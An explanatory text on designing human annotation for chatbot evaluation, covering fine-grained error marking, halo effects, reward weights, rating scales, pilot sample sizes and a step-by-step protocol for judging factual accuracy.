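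Examples can also affect ratings in unintended ways. In the research on ratios, even the order of the ratios from lowest-rated to highest-rated depended on which examples and standards a group had received. If a developer changes the examples halfway through a project, the earlier and later ratings may therefore not be comparable.

### Asking for the parts separately

When Hommers asked about compensation as well as punishment, the victim's carelessness mainly affected the compensation judgments. Researchers can likewise ask more than one question about a chatbot response.

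Wu, Hu and colleagues ran an early test in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). They had crowdworkers mark three kinds of error in long answers to factual questions: text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; facts that a set of Wikipedia passages contradicted or didn't mention; and missing information. Two workers independently marked each of 300 answers.

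| What the workers judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | 83% |
| Whether a sentence contained a factual error | 92% |
| Whether the answer was complete | 85% |

Wu and colleagues say that workers agreed more on each of these judgments than on which of two answers was better. Chance agreement inflates the figures somewhat, because the workers called 75% of the answers incomplete. Two people who did that at random would agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, so 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.

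Detailed feedback, in which workers mark errors, costs more per answer than comparisons do. Both tasks took about 6 minutes per question, but in that time workers marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers with one another. Wu and colleagues conclude that the detailed feedback costs no more, which is true only per question.

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and used all three to train a language model. This model made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text than one trained on overall preferences. When people compared the two models' answers as a whole on 200 questions, they preferred the model trained on detailed feedback 61 times (30.5%) and the other 49 times (24.5%), with ties in the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance.

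Instructions can also make separate questions interfere with one another. Wu and colleagues' workers could give each passage only one label, and were told not to check whether irrelevant passages were true. Suppose an answer contains four false statements. A worker who considers them all relevant records four factual errors, while one who considers two irrelevant records only two. The number of factual errors therefore depends partly on what workers consider relevant. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues excluded sentences labeled only as irrelevant from the factual reward model's training data. A developer who wants to measure accuracy should have annotators check irrelevant statements too.

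### When separate ratings move together

People may still give similar ratings to every quality. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), people rated conversations with voice assistants. Their ratings of response quality and of how well the assistant completed the task had a correlation of 0.79, and each had a correlation of almost 0.78 with overall satisfaction. The two questions seem to have measured much of the same thing.

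Putting each question on its own page may not be enough to separate the answers. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used an AI judge to score over 6 million responses on four aspects, with a separate request for each aspect. The judge could not copy its earlier scores, but the scores for different aspects still correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. The average of the four scores was close to a single measure of overall quality.

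A capable model may write responses that are good in every respect, so to detect a halo effect, the developer has to change one quality and hold the others fixed, for example by inserting a false date into a well-written response. If there is no halo effect, only the accuracy rating should fall, while the clarity rating stays the same. This test requires separate questions, because a single overall rating would fall with or without a halo effect.

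### Whose rules and whose weights

Detailed rules can replace the annotator's view with the designer's. In the study by Wu and colleagues, workers could see a human-written answer, and background information counted as relevant only if it also appeared there. A worker who found any other background fact useful had to mark it as irrelevant. This probably raised agreement, but the labels don't show what the workers themselves found useful. That is fine if the workers' job was to apply the designers' judgment, but not if the designers wanted to learn what readers value.

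Someone also has to decide how much each component counts. Wu and colleagues varied the weight of the relevance reward and kept the weights for facts and completeness fixed. The table shows how the reward models scored the trained models' answers.

| Weight on relevance | Parts of sentences without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
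| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

Halving the weight on relevance made the answers 46% longer and more complete. They also contained fewer factual errors, even though the weight on facts had not changed. The researchers think this is because a strong penalty for irrelevance makes the model use the source passages less.

The researchers, not the people who marked the errors, chose between these models. They settled on 0.3 because it balanced the three rewards. Coyne points out that choosing the weights raises the same question about roles. Designers could set the weights themselves, use evidence about what users want, or let a representative group decide. Asking annotators for an overall preference doesn't avoid the choice, because each annotator then applies their own weights, which nobody records.

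### Choosing the possible answers

The response format should give people a place for opinions that don't belong in the main answer. A separate rating of tone, for example, would serve the same purpose as Gal and Rucker's comment box. The extra rating takes time, so the developer should check that it helps.

An annotator who answers "tie" has compared two responses and found them equal, while one who answers "can't tell" couldn't make the comparison. If the only options are A and B, both annotators have to pick one anyway, and they may do so based on something like tone.

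The range of a scale matters too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people rated the same kinds of material from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, with otherwise identical instructions. Ratings by people and AI judges matched best on the 0 to 5 scale. This is useful for a developer who wants to replace human ratings with automatic ones, but people and AI judges could agree because they share a bias.

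### Training, testing and piloting

Training can help people judge an unfamiliar quantity, as it did when annotators learned to compare routes by partial return. Testing helps find people who can do the task. Wu and colleagues reviewed about 70 submissions to a qualifying test, chose 15 workers, and then monitored their work. The agreement figures therefore come from a carefully selected group, and an average crowdworker with the same instructions might do worse.

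For factual accuracy, the test should use claims the developer has already fact-checked. Selecting people who agree with the designers' overall preferences would be a mistake because it could exclude, for example, a pharmacist who knows more than the designers.

Much recent testing of guidelines has used AI annotators. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) reports that adding guidelines written for people substantially improved every tested AI model's labels on every dataset. We can't tell from this result whether the same guidelines would help people, who may skim a long document or forget it by the end of the day.

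Comparing human and AI judgments can reveal an unclear rule. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts and several AI judges assessed 100 samples against a rubric, a list of requirements that a good response should meet. When the experts said a response had failed a requirement, the AI judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time. But the AI judges also failed some responses that the experts had passed, probably because they treated partly met requirements differently. Two people could easily disagree in the same way, so a rubric should include a rule for responses that partly meet a requirement.

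A pilot study should compare several versions of the instructions, because experts can't reliably predict how people will understand a question. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), it is an open question how people's stated priorities for particular qualities relate to what they reward in practice, and whether the answer depends on how researchers define those qualities.

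The pilot also has to be large enough. Suppose people catch 80% of the errors in hesitant responses and 70% of those in confident ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the developer needs about 290 judgments of each kind of response, each from a different person. A pilot with 20 people would probably miss the difference.

### A protocol for factual accuracy

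Suppose a developer has been asking "Which response is better?" but wants to know which is more accurate. The annotators need to supply evidence about facts, so the developer recruits people who can check the subject matter, gives them suitable sources, and numbers the statements in each response. The instructions could then read as follows.

| Instruction | Reason for it | Result that would show it had failed |
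|---|---|---|
| "Rate how much you like the way each response is written." | Gives people somewhere to express opinions about style | Tone affects accuracy marks just as much as in a group that skips this line |
| "Now judge only whether the statements are true, using the sources provided." | Names the target and the standard | When people restate the task, some say they are judging helpfulness |
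| "Do not count tone, length or layout for or against a response." | Excludes the most likely contaminants | The same statements get different marks when the tone changes |
| "Mark each statement true, false or can't tell. Paste the sentence from the source that settles it." | Makes it harder to rely on a general impression | The pasted sentences don't support the marks |
| "Check statements that are off the topic too." | Keeps relevance out of the accuracy marks | People miss more planted errors in irrelevant statements than in relevant ones |
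| "If you find no answer within five minutes, mark can't tell." | Avoids forcing people to guess | People mark statements true or false when the sources don't mention them |

The developer can test the protocol with four versions of a response about the first ascent of Mount Everest. Two give the correct year, 1953, and two give 1954. In each pair, one version sounds confident and the other hesitant. Different people check each version. If they catch the wrong year less often when the response sounds confident, or mark the correct year as false more often when it sounds hesitant, tone is still affecting their answers.

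If the protocol fails this test, the pasted sentences can help show why. Someone who pastes a sentence containing "1953" and still marks "1954" as true was probably careless. Someone who pastes a sentence about the mountain's height may not have found the right part of the source, and a better source would help them more than another warning about tone.

The protocol is much slower than asking for a preference. Each statement can take up to five minutes, so a response with ten statements could take 50 minutes. The crowdworkers who overlooked errors in assertive text typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of responses. A developer might therefore use the protocol on a small sample to find out how far quicker judgments can be trusted.

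The developer has to choose a rule for working out from the annotators' marks which response is more accurate. If response A has 2 false statements out of 20 and response B has 1 out of 5, B has fewer errors but A has a lower error rate (10% against 20%). Counting errors favours short responses, while using the error rate lets a system improve its score by adding obviously true statements. Both rules count a wrong date the same as a dangerous dosage, so the developer also has to decide how much more a serious error should count.
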